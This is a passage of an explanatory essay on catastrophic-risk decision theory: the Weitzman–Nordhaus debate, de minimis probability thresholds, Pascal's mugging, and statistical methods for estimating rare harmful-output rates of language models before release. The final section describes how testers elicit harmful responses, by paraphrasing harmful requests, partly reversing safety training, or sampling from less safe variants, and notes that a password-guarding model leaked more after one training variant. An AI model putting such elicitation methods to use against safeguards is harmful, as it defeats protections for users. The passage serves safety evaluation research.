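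Nordhaus also questioned Weitzman's climate figures. Weitzman had estimated a probability of about 5% that a doubling of greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and about 1% that it would cause more than 20°C. He based these figures, which he called "wildly uncertain", on 22 published studies, with an allowance for carbon released from thawing soils. Nordhaus objected that averaging the studies' 95th percentiles exaggerates the risk if the studies contain independent evidence. For example, if one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, the average of their error margins is more than ten times as wide as the margin from pooling the data.

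Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, conceded that Nordhaus had a valid point in principle, because it is not clear how best to combine such studies. But he thought it mattered less in practice, because he believed most climate scientists would rather treat most of the 22 studies as different models than as repeated observations from the same one. He added that his argument would still hold with even a 2% chance of 10°C.

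Nordhaus's deeper objection is that the dismal theorem assigns a value to the future without comparing policies. Suppose a defence system could stop asteroids up to a kilometre across and nothing larger. The expected loss from larger asteroids might be infinite, but it would be the same with or without the system, so only the smaller ones matter to the decision. An analyst can see this by comparing the options in each state of the world and then averaging the differences, because subtracting one infinite expected loss from another gives no answer.

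This extends the cancellation of omitted losses described earlier to unlimited losses. Like the earlier version, it does not help with a policy that changes the worst cases, as cutting greenhouse gas emissions would. Nordhaus's *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) concludes that there is no universal rule for when to apply cost-benefit analysis.

### Weitzman's reply

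In his 2011 article, Weitzman called infinity "a side show" and said the real issue was that the results were not robust. Limiting the temperature, the damage or the utility function can always remove the infinity, but the finite number that replaces it may still be very large and may depend on details of the limit that nobody can check. Weitzman had already made this point using Nordhaus's criticism of the utility function, because Nordhaus's own climate model uses the same kind of function.

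To show how hard it is to set a limit, Weitzman valued an American life at about 200 years of income. His fat-tailed estimate gave about a 1 in 20 chance of at least 10°C of warming if greenhouse gases reached 800 parts per million. If such warming meant the death of humanity, avoiding the risk would be worth ten years' income to each person. He admitted that the calculation had "many serious flaws". It ignored, for instance, that the catastrophe would take centuries to arrive.

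A model can include extreme temperatures and still in effect omit catastrophe if it underestimates the damage they cause. In Nordhaus's DICE, a well-known climate-economy model, 10°C of warming reduces output by 19%. After two centuries of 2% annual growth, people would then be 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. With such mild damage, even a fat-tailed temperature distribution makes little difference to the results. Weitzman acknowledged that the damage formula was meant only for small temperature changes, but economists who used it for large ones in effect omitted the tail.

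He also argued that a policymaker who considers a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model equally likely to be right should lean towards the fat-tailed one. In the climate sensitivity example, averaging the two distributions gives a 0.7% chance of exceeding 10°C, which is half the fat-tailed figure but about 10,000 times the thin-tailed one. A model's tail can therefore affect the decision even when the model is unlikely to be right.

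Weitzman's 2009 list of possible global catastrophes included climate change, pandemics, asteroids, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He considered climate change the most worrying but said this might be little more than intuition. His test was how far existing knowledge limits the worst case. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth, for example, and he put the chance of one striking within two centuries at about a ten-thousandth of his figure for 20°C of warming. He made no such comparison for runaway computer systems.

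### What later studies found

In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) looked for fat tails in three models that the US government had used to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They ran each model 100,000 times and measured how quickly the highest estimates became rarer. DICE and PAGE had thin tails, but FUND had a tail so fat at low discount rates that the average did not exist. In the published version (2022), they also reported "qualified support" for the theorem from estimates in the wider literature.

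The thin tails are weaker evidence than they seem, because they partly reflect the modellers' assumptions. PAGE draws its uncertain quantities from distributions with fixed upper and lower limits, so it cannot draw values outside them.

Dietz (2011), in *High Impact, Low Probability*, put fat-tailed distributions into PAGE and found that the results depended strongly on the tail, though the discount rate could still matter. Frank reports that when Dietz capped losses at 99% of consumption, the average social cost of carbon in one scenario was $224 or $378 a tonne, depending on the discount rate and risk aversion. A US government estimate from the same model was about $43, but it used a different discount rate, so the figures are not exactly comparable.

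Learning could reduce the need to estimate the tail in advance. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly 2021), a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, describes a model in which observing temperatures for a few decades makes extreme climate sensitivities much less plausible. The best policy in this model is to cut emissions more at first and then adjust. Weitzman doubted that people could correct course in time, because about 70% of the peak excess carbon dioxide would remain after a century without emissions.

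The results also depend on which quantity economists limit. In one study that Conte and Kelly describe, capping possible warming anywhere between 20°C and 50°C hardly changed the amount people should pay to avoid climate damage, 3% to 5% of consumption. But that study assumed that 11°C of warming would cost only 20% of output. Another study set a minimum level of consumption instead. If the minimum was 0.5% of today's level, people should pay 10% of their consumption each year to prevent all warming. If it was one ten-millionth of today's level, they should pay 99%.

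Even a difference this large may not change the decision. Conte and Kelly note that in DICE, ending all carbon emissions costs about 7.4% of world output. A planner willing to pay 10% and one willing to pay 99% would therefore both choose zero emissions, unless stronger measures such as removing carbon dioxide from the air were also available. If planners kept lowering the cut-off in such a case, the expected loss would keep growing, but the best policy would stop changing once it reached zero emissions.

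## May very small probabilities be ignored?

An analyst who follows Nordhaus's method keeps lowering the cut-off until the recommendation stops changing. An analyst can instead choose a threshold in advance and treat every probability below it as zero. Regulators call this the de minimis principle, after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Philosophers call it probability discounting, and they call the probabilities below the threshold rationally negligible.

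Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish two versions of the principle. One ignores any outcome whose probability is below a threshold, however severe the outcome. The other ignores an outcome only if its probability multiplied by its severity is below a threshold. Suppose a release has a one in two million chance of causing the $100 billion catastrophe. An analyst using a probability threshold of one in a million would ignore the catastrophe. If she applied a threshold to expected loss instead, she would have to decide whether $50,000 is small enough to ignore.

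Proposed thresholds for ignoring a probability differ enormously (Petra Kosonen, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, 2022). In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000. He took this to be a 56-year-old man's chance of dying on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds. The philosopher Bradley Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks reasonable people may set different thresholds.

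### The case for a threshold

The best-known argument for ignoring tiny probabilities is a story called Pascal's mugging. As Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, tells it, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway. He promises to bring back many times the money tomorrow, but Pascal finds larger promises less believable and refuses. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion days:

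1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) − 1 = 99

Pascal expects to gain 99 happy days and hands over the wallet. He could have refused if his doubts had grown as fast as the promises, as they did when the mugger offered money. But if he gives any fixed probability, however small, to the mugger being able and willing to deliver whatever he promises, a large enough promise will make the expected gain exceed the value of the wallet.

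*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, because otherwise they will, in some situations, very probably end up "poor and on death's door" for no good reason. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also gives a sensible price for the St Petersburg game, in which a player wins $2ⁿ if a coin first lands heads on the nth toss. Each possible n adds $1 to the expected prize, so the total is infinite, yet few people would pay even $20 to play. A threshold of one in a million excludes every result after the nineteenth toss, which makes the game worth about $19.

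Monton also argues that averages are a good guide only for someone who can repeat a bet many times, and that a human life is too short for extreme long shots to pay off. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, grants that this argument has some force when people choose for themselves. He thinks it has less force in ethics, because how well the world goes depends on the separate decisions of very many people.

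The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that people cannot calculate probabilities exactly, so any rule they can follow needs a margin of error. Since everyone agrees that people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, he concludes that they must also be allowed to ignore outcomes whose probability is very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that this new rule would need its own margin of error, which would double the threshold, and that repeating this step would eventually let people ignore everything. He adds that the version Smith prefers would not help Pascal, because when the number of outcomes is finite, its threshold can fall below the probability of the least likely one.

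### Fanaticism and the devil's offers

Wilkinson defines fanaticism as the view that, for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of winning a large enough finite prize is better than the sure benefit. The equivalent view about harms is that, for any certain loss, a tiny chance of a sufficiently bad loss is worse. Wilkinson accepts that fanaticism is counterintuitive, but he doubts that intuition is reliable here. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He defends fanaticism mainly because he thinks the ways of avoiding it are worse.

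Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, illustrate the difficulty with a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 99.9%. He then offers more such trades, each multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks like an improvement because the prize grows so much and its probability hardly changes, but after 50,000 trades her chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹.

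To avoid this result, she must refuse one of the trades or deny that a series of improvements always leaves her with something better than she started with. If she refuses a trade, then at that point no prize, however large, would compensate for a slightly lower chance of success. A threshold of one in a million would make her stop after 13,808 trades, when she had already exchanged a certain year of life for a chance barely above one in a million. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that no threshold seems to rule out all the objectionable long shots without also ruling out acceptable ones, although a vague threshold might lessen the problem.

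### How finely to divide the outcomes

Partition invariance fails when an analyst applies a probability threshold to each outcome, because dividing a catastrophe into more detailed scenarios can remove it from the model. Suppose the $100 billion catastrophe has a 0.5% chance under full release, well above a threshold of one in a million. If the analyst splits it into 10,000 equally likely scenarios by date, cause and first system to fail, each has a chance of one in two million. Every scenario then falls below the threshold, so the model omits the catastrophe, even though its total probability is still 0.5%.

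Kosonen mentions that this could be repaired by counting outcomes as the same if they are equally good or bad. Scenarios that each cost exactly $100 billion would then count as one outcome, but even slightly different losses would still count as separate outcomes. In an example from Beckstead and Thomas, a person will receive a random length of extra life between zero and one year. Each exact length has a probability of zero, so someone who applied the threshold would have to ignore every possible outcome.

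Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that a person who excludes a possibility also stops caring how bad it is. A company that ignores probabilities below one in a million would be indifferent between a one in two million chance of losing $100 billion and the same chance of human extinction.

### Small risks add up

Suppose regulators allow any release whose chance of catastrophe is below one in a million, and developers make 10,000 releases with a chance of one in two million each. Every release passes. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

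1 − (1 − 1/2,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.5%

which is 5,000 times the threshold. At $100 billion per catastrophe, the expected loss is about $500 million. A precaution that removed the risk for $10,000 per release would cost $100 million in total and save about $400 million overall. But a developer who applied the threshold to each release would see no benefit in it.

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that any threshold for ignoring small probabilities faces a dilemma. If each local decision-maker applies the threshold separately, they may together accept a risk that is almost certain to kill someone. If a regulator applies it to the whole population over time, she has to predict every related risk, including those from products that do not exist yet. Nobody can do that, and a rule that required it would not save any effort. Population size also matters. A one in a trillion chance of death for each person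 would kill about 100 million people in a population of 10²⁰.

The risk researchers Aven and Seif defended the de minimis principle as "meaningful and useful" in practice. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responds to their defence. The practical view has some merit, because a threshold can lead to the same choices as a full cost-benefit analysis if very small risks are usually the most expensive to remove. But this depends on what precautions cost, and the $10,000 precaution above was cheap.

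Rounding down can also stop people from preventing a disaster that is already on its way. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If enough operators try, one will almost certainly succeed. But if each operator treats her own chance as zero, nobody tries and the asteroid hits.

### Free safeguards and broken plans

Lundgren and Stefánsson describe an analyst who ranks paints for a playground by health risk alone. Two paints are identical except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. If the chance that such a child will come to the playground is below the threshold, the analyst must rank the paints equally. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it turns out at least as well in every state and better in some. An AI developer who followed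 the rule would likewise see no reason to install a free safeguard against a catastrophe with a one in two million chance of happening.

The developer could use the ignored outcomes to break ties. It would then install the free safeguard but refuse one that cost a dollar and saved $50,000 on average. Kosonen adds that tie-breaking does not prevent violations of dominance in more complicated cases.

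In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* (2022), the philosopher Martin Smith proposes defining negligible risk by how abnormal it would be for the event to happen, rather than by its probability. Lundgren and Stefánsson respond in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* that if cancer from a harmful paint is abnormal enough to ignore, the analyst still has to call that paint and a harmless one equally good. Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* answers their objections and outlines ways to modify the theory.

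Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also leads to inconsistent plans, because new evidence can raise a probability above the threshold. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 2,000 chance of containing a fault, and the fault would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe. The combined chance is 1 in 2 million, which is below the company's threshold, so the company ignores the catastrophe before release. If it later found the fault, the expected loss would be $100 million, and a $50 million recall would be worthwhile.

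The company can foresee this before release. At that stage, however, it counts the 1 in 2,000 chance of paying $50 million for a recall but not the harm the recall would prevent. It would therefore pay up to $25,000 for a contract that forbade it from ever recalling the system, and it would regret the contract as soon as the fault appeared.

Decision theorists construct similar sequences, called money pumps, in which a person pays for something she could have kept for free. Kosonen thinks money pumps may be one of the hardest problems for every version of probability discounting. Fanatics are vulnerable too, at least in games with unlimited prizes. After a St Petersburg game with prizes in happy lives, a fanatic would give up whatever she had just won to play again.

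### What the alternatives cost

Bounded utility avoids Pascal's mugging by limiting how good or bad any outcome can be. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require such a limit. The drawback is that further harm matters less as the total grows. Suppose, for example, that the badness of N billion deaths is N/(N + 1), which never reaches 1.

| Certain loss | Badness | Gamble | Expected badness |
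|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 0.0001 | 10% chance of 8 million deaths | 0.0008 |
| 100 million deaths | 0.091 | 10% chance of 8 billion deaths | 0.089 |

The chooser prefers the certain loss in the top row but a 10% chance that everyone dies in the bottom row, where every number of deaths is a thousand times larger. Wilkinson objects to this dependence on scale, because if every life counts equally, multiplying all the outcomes by the same number should not change how the options rank. Beckstead and Thomas object that bounded utility makes people seek risks when the stakes are worst. It also makes the value of helping people today depend on how much good exists in distant galaxies. A much higher limit on utility would avoid the reversal in the table, but a small chance of human extinction would then keep almost its full weight.

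Tail discounting, which Beckstead and Thomas define but do not endorse, applies the threshold to the two ends of the range of outcomes instead of to single outcomes. The analyst ranks the outcomes from worst to best. She sets aside an outcome if the chance of doing that badly or worse, or that well or better, is no higher than the threshold, and uses the outcomes she set aside only to break ties. Splitting the 0.5% catastrophe into 10,000 scenarios no longer makes it disappear, because the scenarios together make up 0.5% of cases and she sets aside at most the worst millionth.

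Small risks can still accumulate across releases, and Kosonen finds that tail discounting is vulnerable to a money pump. Tail discounting also makes tiny differences in probability decisive. With a threshold of one in a million, a global catastrophe with a probability just below the threshold would count for less than a minor injury with a probability just above it. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must accept either this kind of sensitivity or the dependence on scale that comes with bounded utility.

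Judging policies instead of single acts takes into account how small risks add up. The lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100, so *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seat belt on one trip as part of a general commitment to reducing that risk. Regulators could likewise assess the policy of approving releases that each have a one-in-two-million chance of catastrophe, which adds up to a 0.5% chance over 10,000 releases. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value in every decision if they considered the whole series. People who accept this argument do not need a threshold below which probabilities are ignored.

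But someone has to decide which acts belong to the series. A developer could describe its release as one of 10,000 or as the only one of its kind. If the developer still ignores probabilities below a threshold but applies the threshold to the whole series, its duties also depend on what others do. In Kosonen's asteroid case, this approach implies that an operator with thousands of colleagues should try to stop the asteroid, but the operator of the only defence system should not. Averaging over a series also assumes that the series will continue, and extinction would end it.

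An analyst can avoid these problems in a particular choice by checking whether the omitted losses could differ between the options by more than the decision margin. This test can justify ignoring a small probability, but only after she has considered how large the loss could be and how often people will take the same risk.

### Which catastrophes would fall below a threshold?

The probability that the mugger will keep his promise, one in 10 quadrillion, is below every threshold mentioned here. Weitzman's figures imply that the chance of a large asteroid strike within two centuries is about one in a million, which is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but far above Monton's.

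Published estimates for AI are much higher than these thresholds. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and AI specialists gave 3%. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in January 2024, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Even 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold, the highest of the three.

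These estimates are for AI as a whole, whereas a company choosing between full and staged release needs to know how much its own choice changes the risk. That change could be below a threshold even if the total risk is not. The table shows the largest expected loss an analyst could ignore under each threshold. It values extinction at $10 million for each of 8 billion people, or $80 quadrillion, a rough figure that leaves out future generations.

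| Threshold | Ignored loss, $100 billion catastrophe | Ignored loss, extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | $10 million | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | $0.7 million | $550 billion |
| 1 in a million | $100,000 | $80 billion |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | Less than a cent | $40 |

Full release leads by $180 million in the coarse model. None of these thresholds could change the recommendation for the $100 billion catastrophe, because the expected loss ignored is always smaller than that lead. For extinction, every threshold except Monton's could change it. If full release raised the chance of extinction by one in ten million, its expected cost would be $8 billion, but an analyst with a threshold of one in a million would leave it out.

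Monton's threshold is low enough to keep that risk in the model, but it may also require the model to include some odd claims. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint and bases his argument on the infinitesimal chance that everyday actions will affect humanity's long-term future.

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes low objective chances, such as those in a fair lottery, from low credences that reflect uncertainty about how the world works. A one-in-ten-million probability that a new AI system causes a catastrophe would be such a credence, so the case for rounding it down to zero depends partly on whether anyone can reliably estimate so small a probability.

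## Can testing before release show how likely rare failures are?

Developers can run a language model many times before release to gather direct evidence about the chance of one kind of rare failure, a harmful response. Ordinary tests can rule out only failures common enough that they would probably appear in the number of tests run. Researchers have adapted statistical methods to estimate the chance of much rarer failures, but the estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and they cover only the kinds of input that the developer thought to test.

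### What a test without failures shows

Suppose each use of a system fails independently with probability p. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to exp(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on p is about

3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Winkler, Smith and Fryback call this the Rule of Three in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. A million clean tests give a limit of 3 in a million, which is compatible with 30,000 failures in ten billion uses. To bring the limit down to one failure in ten billion uses, a developer would need 30 billion clean tests.

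A decision table needs an expected number of failures, which the limit does not provide. To estimate that number, a developer has to start with some view of the failure rate before testing. If every rate from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely beforehand, a million tests without a failure would give an expected rate of about one in a million, or 10,000 failures in ten billion uses. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives half as many, and the tests cannot show which starting point is better.

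Medical researchers face the same problem when a drug trial reports no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long, and then applying the 3/n limit.

AI developers also publish test results with no failures. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an evaluation of an OpenAI model that found no cases of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. By the Rule of Three, the true rate could still be about 1 in 930.

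A test that finds no failures is even less useful for comparing two options. Reichherzer and colleagues trained a small open model further to write more secure code. In 2,000 runs each, the original and the retrained model typically produced no failures, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs in total to show that it had. A choice between two ways of releasing a system likewise depends on the difference between two small risks, and a test can be too small to detect that difference even if both results look reassuring.

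Failures may also be concentrated in a few inputs. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) imagine that one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts would probably include no such prompts, while ten billion uses would include about 100.

### Forecasting the worst query from the highest scores

A test can reveal more if it measures how likely each query is to cause a failure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe response a thousand times and a harmful one the next time. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, call a query's chance of producing the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost always produce a safe response in a single test, but it is much more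 worrying than a query with a probability of one in a trillion.

Their method converts each probability p into a score:

s = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p and spreads out probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude. Let S(s) be the share of queries that score above s. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, implies that for a wide class of distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line at the top end:

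log S(s) = as + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The score that one query in n exceeds is then

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

and the formula exp(−exp(−Q(n))) converts it back into a probability. The table shows an invented example in which a developer has tested 1,000 queries and extends the line to larger numbers.

| Number of queries | Score that one query exceeds | Probability of failure for that query |
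|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.63 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 (tested) | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.00 | 6.5% |

The developer would probably have seen no failures in a test with one response per query, but could still forecast that the worst of a million queries will produce a failure about one time in 15.

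To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their base models. Anthropic released Haiku and Sonnet in 2024, so the results are little direct evidence about the much more capable models of late 2026.

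The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries. Fitting only the highest scores helps because ordinary queries provide little information about extreme ones. When Jones and colleagues used 900 test queries to forecast a deployment of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten in 86% of cases.

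Some of the other forecasts were very far off. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so if 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the rest must have averaged at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Many of these large errors probably mattered little in practice, since some of the true probabilities were far below one in a trillion and the average absolute error was under two percentage points.

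Most of these tests also measured the probability of one particular sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any responses. But a model can convey the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telltale keyword. Forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by a factor of only about 1.5 on average. This task was easier, though, because so few samples can measure only fairly high probabilities.

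Small risks add up across queries, so a release decision depends on more than the worst query. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one failure in all the queries. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 20.

In the running example, if full release really adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, any estimate below the break-even figure of 0.18 percentage points would wrongly favor full release. A forecast that is usually right to within a factor of ten can therefore reveal a danger that a company had missed, but it may be too rough to settle a choice this close.

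### Why the forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two assumptions behind the forecast. The scores must stay on the same straight line up to the size of the deployment, and the test must include the kinds of input that will score highest in deployment. If a dangerous kind of input is too rare to appear in the test but common enough to appear in deployment, the line describes only the other inputs.

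Splitting the forecast error into three parts shows how each assumption affects the forecast. The first part is random noise, which differs between models only in scale. It usually makes the forecast too high, because the top test scores are on average rarer than the standard method assumes. The second comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than a straight line as inputs get rarer, and too high if they level off. The third comes from kinds of input missing from the tests, which can only make the forecast lower.

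Schwarzer and Niekum then tested the method on eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using real user prompts labelled as toxic in a public collection of conversations. The models had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour). The risk score was based on the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the worst size for each model, the highest real probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

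These forecasts used only 44 test prompts, far fewer than most of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, and the range describes each model at its worst. A related check on the smallest Qwen3 model used larger tests and deployments ten times the size of the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. Larger tests did not steadily reduce the error, and its direction changed, so a developer cannot correct for it by always adjusting the forecast the same way.

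### Training a model to have a predictable tail

If a model's behaviour on common inputs carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, no method can forecast rare failures from common inputs alone. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model during training. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

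Training a model to make its failures easier to forecast can make it more dangerous, because a model that always fails is perfectly predictable. In one experiment, a small language model had instructions never to reveal a password. Training on the forecast error alone cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the training method prevents this by blocking any direct adjustment that would raise an input's risk score.

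With that safeguard, training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model only to leak less. In a second experiment, where an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, the method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, slightly less than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for better performance.

The results on real prompts were more modest. In the first attempts, both this training and ordinary safety training ruined the models, and most of their replies were just asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence for their method. A version of their method designed to change the model as little as possible left it able to answer normally and reduced the squared forecast error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The error itself, measured in orders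 of magnitude, therefore shrank by a factor of about 1.8. Forecasts improved for 33 of the 40 groups of prompts held back for testing.

Training on a risk score can also make the score less informative. For example, a model trained not to start with an offensive word might use one later in the sentence. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in the password experiment by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. Schwarzer and Niekum have not tried the method on models with more than 8 billion parameters. The method also requires a large set of scored inputs for training, though later forecasts need only small sets.

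### Making rare failures common enough to count

To forecast the worst query, testers must estimate each query's failure probability, which may be too small to measure by counting failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how many failures a test can miss when it checks only one response per request. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. For each model, the table compares the share of requests whose most likely answer was harmful with the share that drew at least one harmful response in 10,000 random samples.

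| Model | Most likely answer | At least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the middle column but differ by ten percentage points in the right-hand one.

Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that produces harmful responses more often, and then correct for the alteration. If h(x) is 1 for a harmful response x and 0 for any other, the estimate is the average over all the samples of

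h(x) × P(x under the original model) / P(x under the altered model)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful response once in 10,000 responses and the altered one does so half the time. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 will be harmful, with an average weight of 1/5,000 each. These weights add up to about 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct rate, 1 in 10,000. Direct sampling would need 10,000 responses on average to find one failure. In the experiments, importance sampling matched estimates from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

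Angell and colleagues also had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to defeat any safeguard. The paraphrases often changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. For one request to one model, the probability rose from about 5 in a trillion with the original wording to 0.15% with the riskiest paraphrase. A precise estimate for a single prompt is therefore a poor guide to what will happen when thousands of people ask the same thing in their own words.

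Angell and colleagues used estimates from 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the remaining 70%, with good results. But the 70% that stood in for deployment was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, so the experiment did not test whether predictions hold when deployment is several orders of magnitude larger.

Importance sampling can underestimate the failure rate if the altered model fails in different ways from the original, because the sample will usually miss failures that the altered model rarely produces. Two related methods measure how the failure rate changes as the model is gradually altered. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), blend a model with a less safe variant in varying proportions. The logarithm of the failure rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original, so they measure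 the rate where failures are common and extend the line to the original model. They needed up to 30 times fewer samples than direct sampling to identify which requests a small model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts.

Reichherzer and colleagues find the slope of that line from a single batch of responses. They partly undo, and then reverse, the effect of a model's safety training until failures are common, and use the probabilities of the failed responses to calculate how fast the failure rate is changing. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct sampling. The method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 by checking around 1,000 responses, but the straight line is an observed pattern that isn't guaranteed to hold.

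Methods that make a model less safe also have a practical drawback. Schwarzer and Niekum note that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during an evaluation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model. It pauses a set of responses partway through, groups them by how likely they seem to end in a failure, and makes more copies of those in the rare, dangerous groups. Each copy gets a smaller share of the copied response's weight, so the estimates are correct on average however the responses are grouped, and poor grouping only makes individual estimates less precise. Even this method aims to produce more failures than ordinary testing would.

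The rarest events so far come from a very small model. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, studied a model trained on simple children's stories and asked how often it would write something very hard to read. They used a standard readability formula based on the lengths of words and sentences. If φ(x) is the score of a text x and P(x) its probability, they sampled texts in proportion to

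exp(−λφ(x)) × P(x)

where negative values of λ favour texts with high scores. To do this, they repeatedly cut a story at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version by a rule that produces the right proportions in the long run. They then combined samples for many values of λ to recover the original probabilities. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generated texts were enough to study events estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion.

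Nobody can check a probability that small by direct sampling. Dorman and colleagues found that some tail estimates might change substantially with longer runs, although they were probably of the right order of magnitude. Many of the extreme texts were stories about a rhinoceros, not sophisticated prose. The stories broke down into one syllable repeated dozens of times, which the formula counted as an extremely long word.

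Their method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the event of interest. Readability does this, but a model's output may show no partial signs of a serious failure, which leaves the sampler without a score to guide it. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a related quantity that changes more smoothly, but the accuracy of the result then depends on how closely that quantity tracks the failure.

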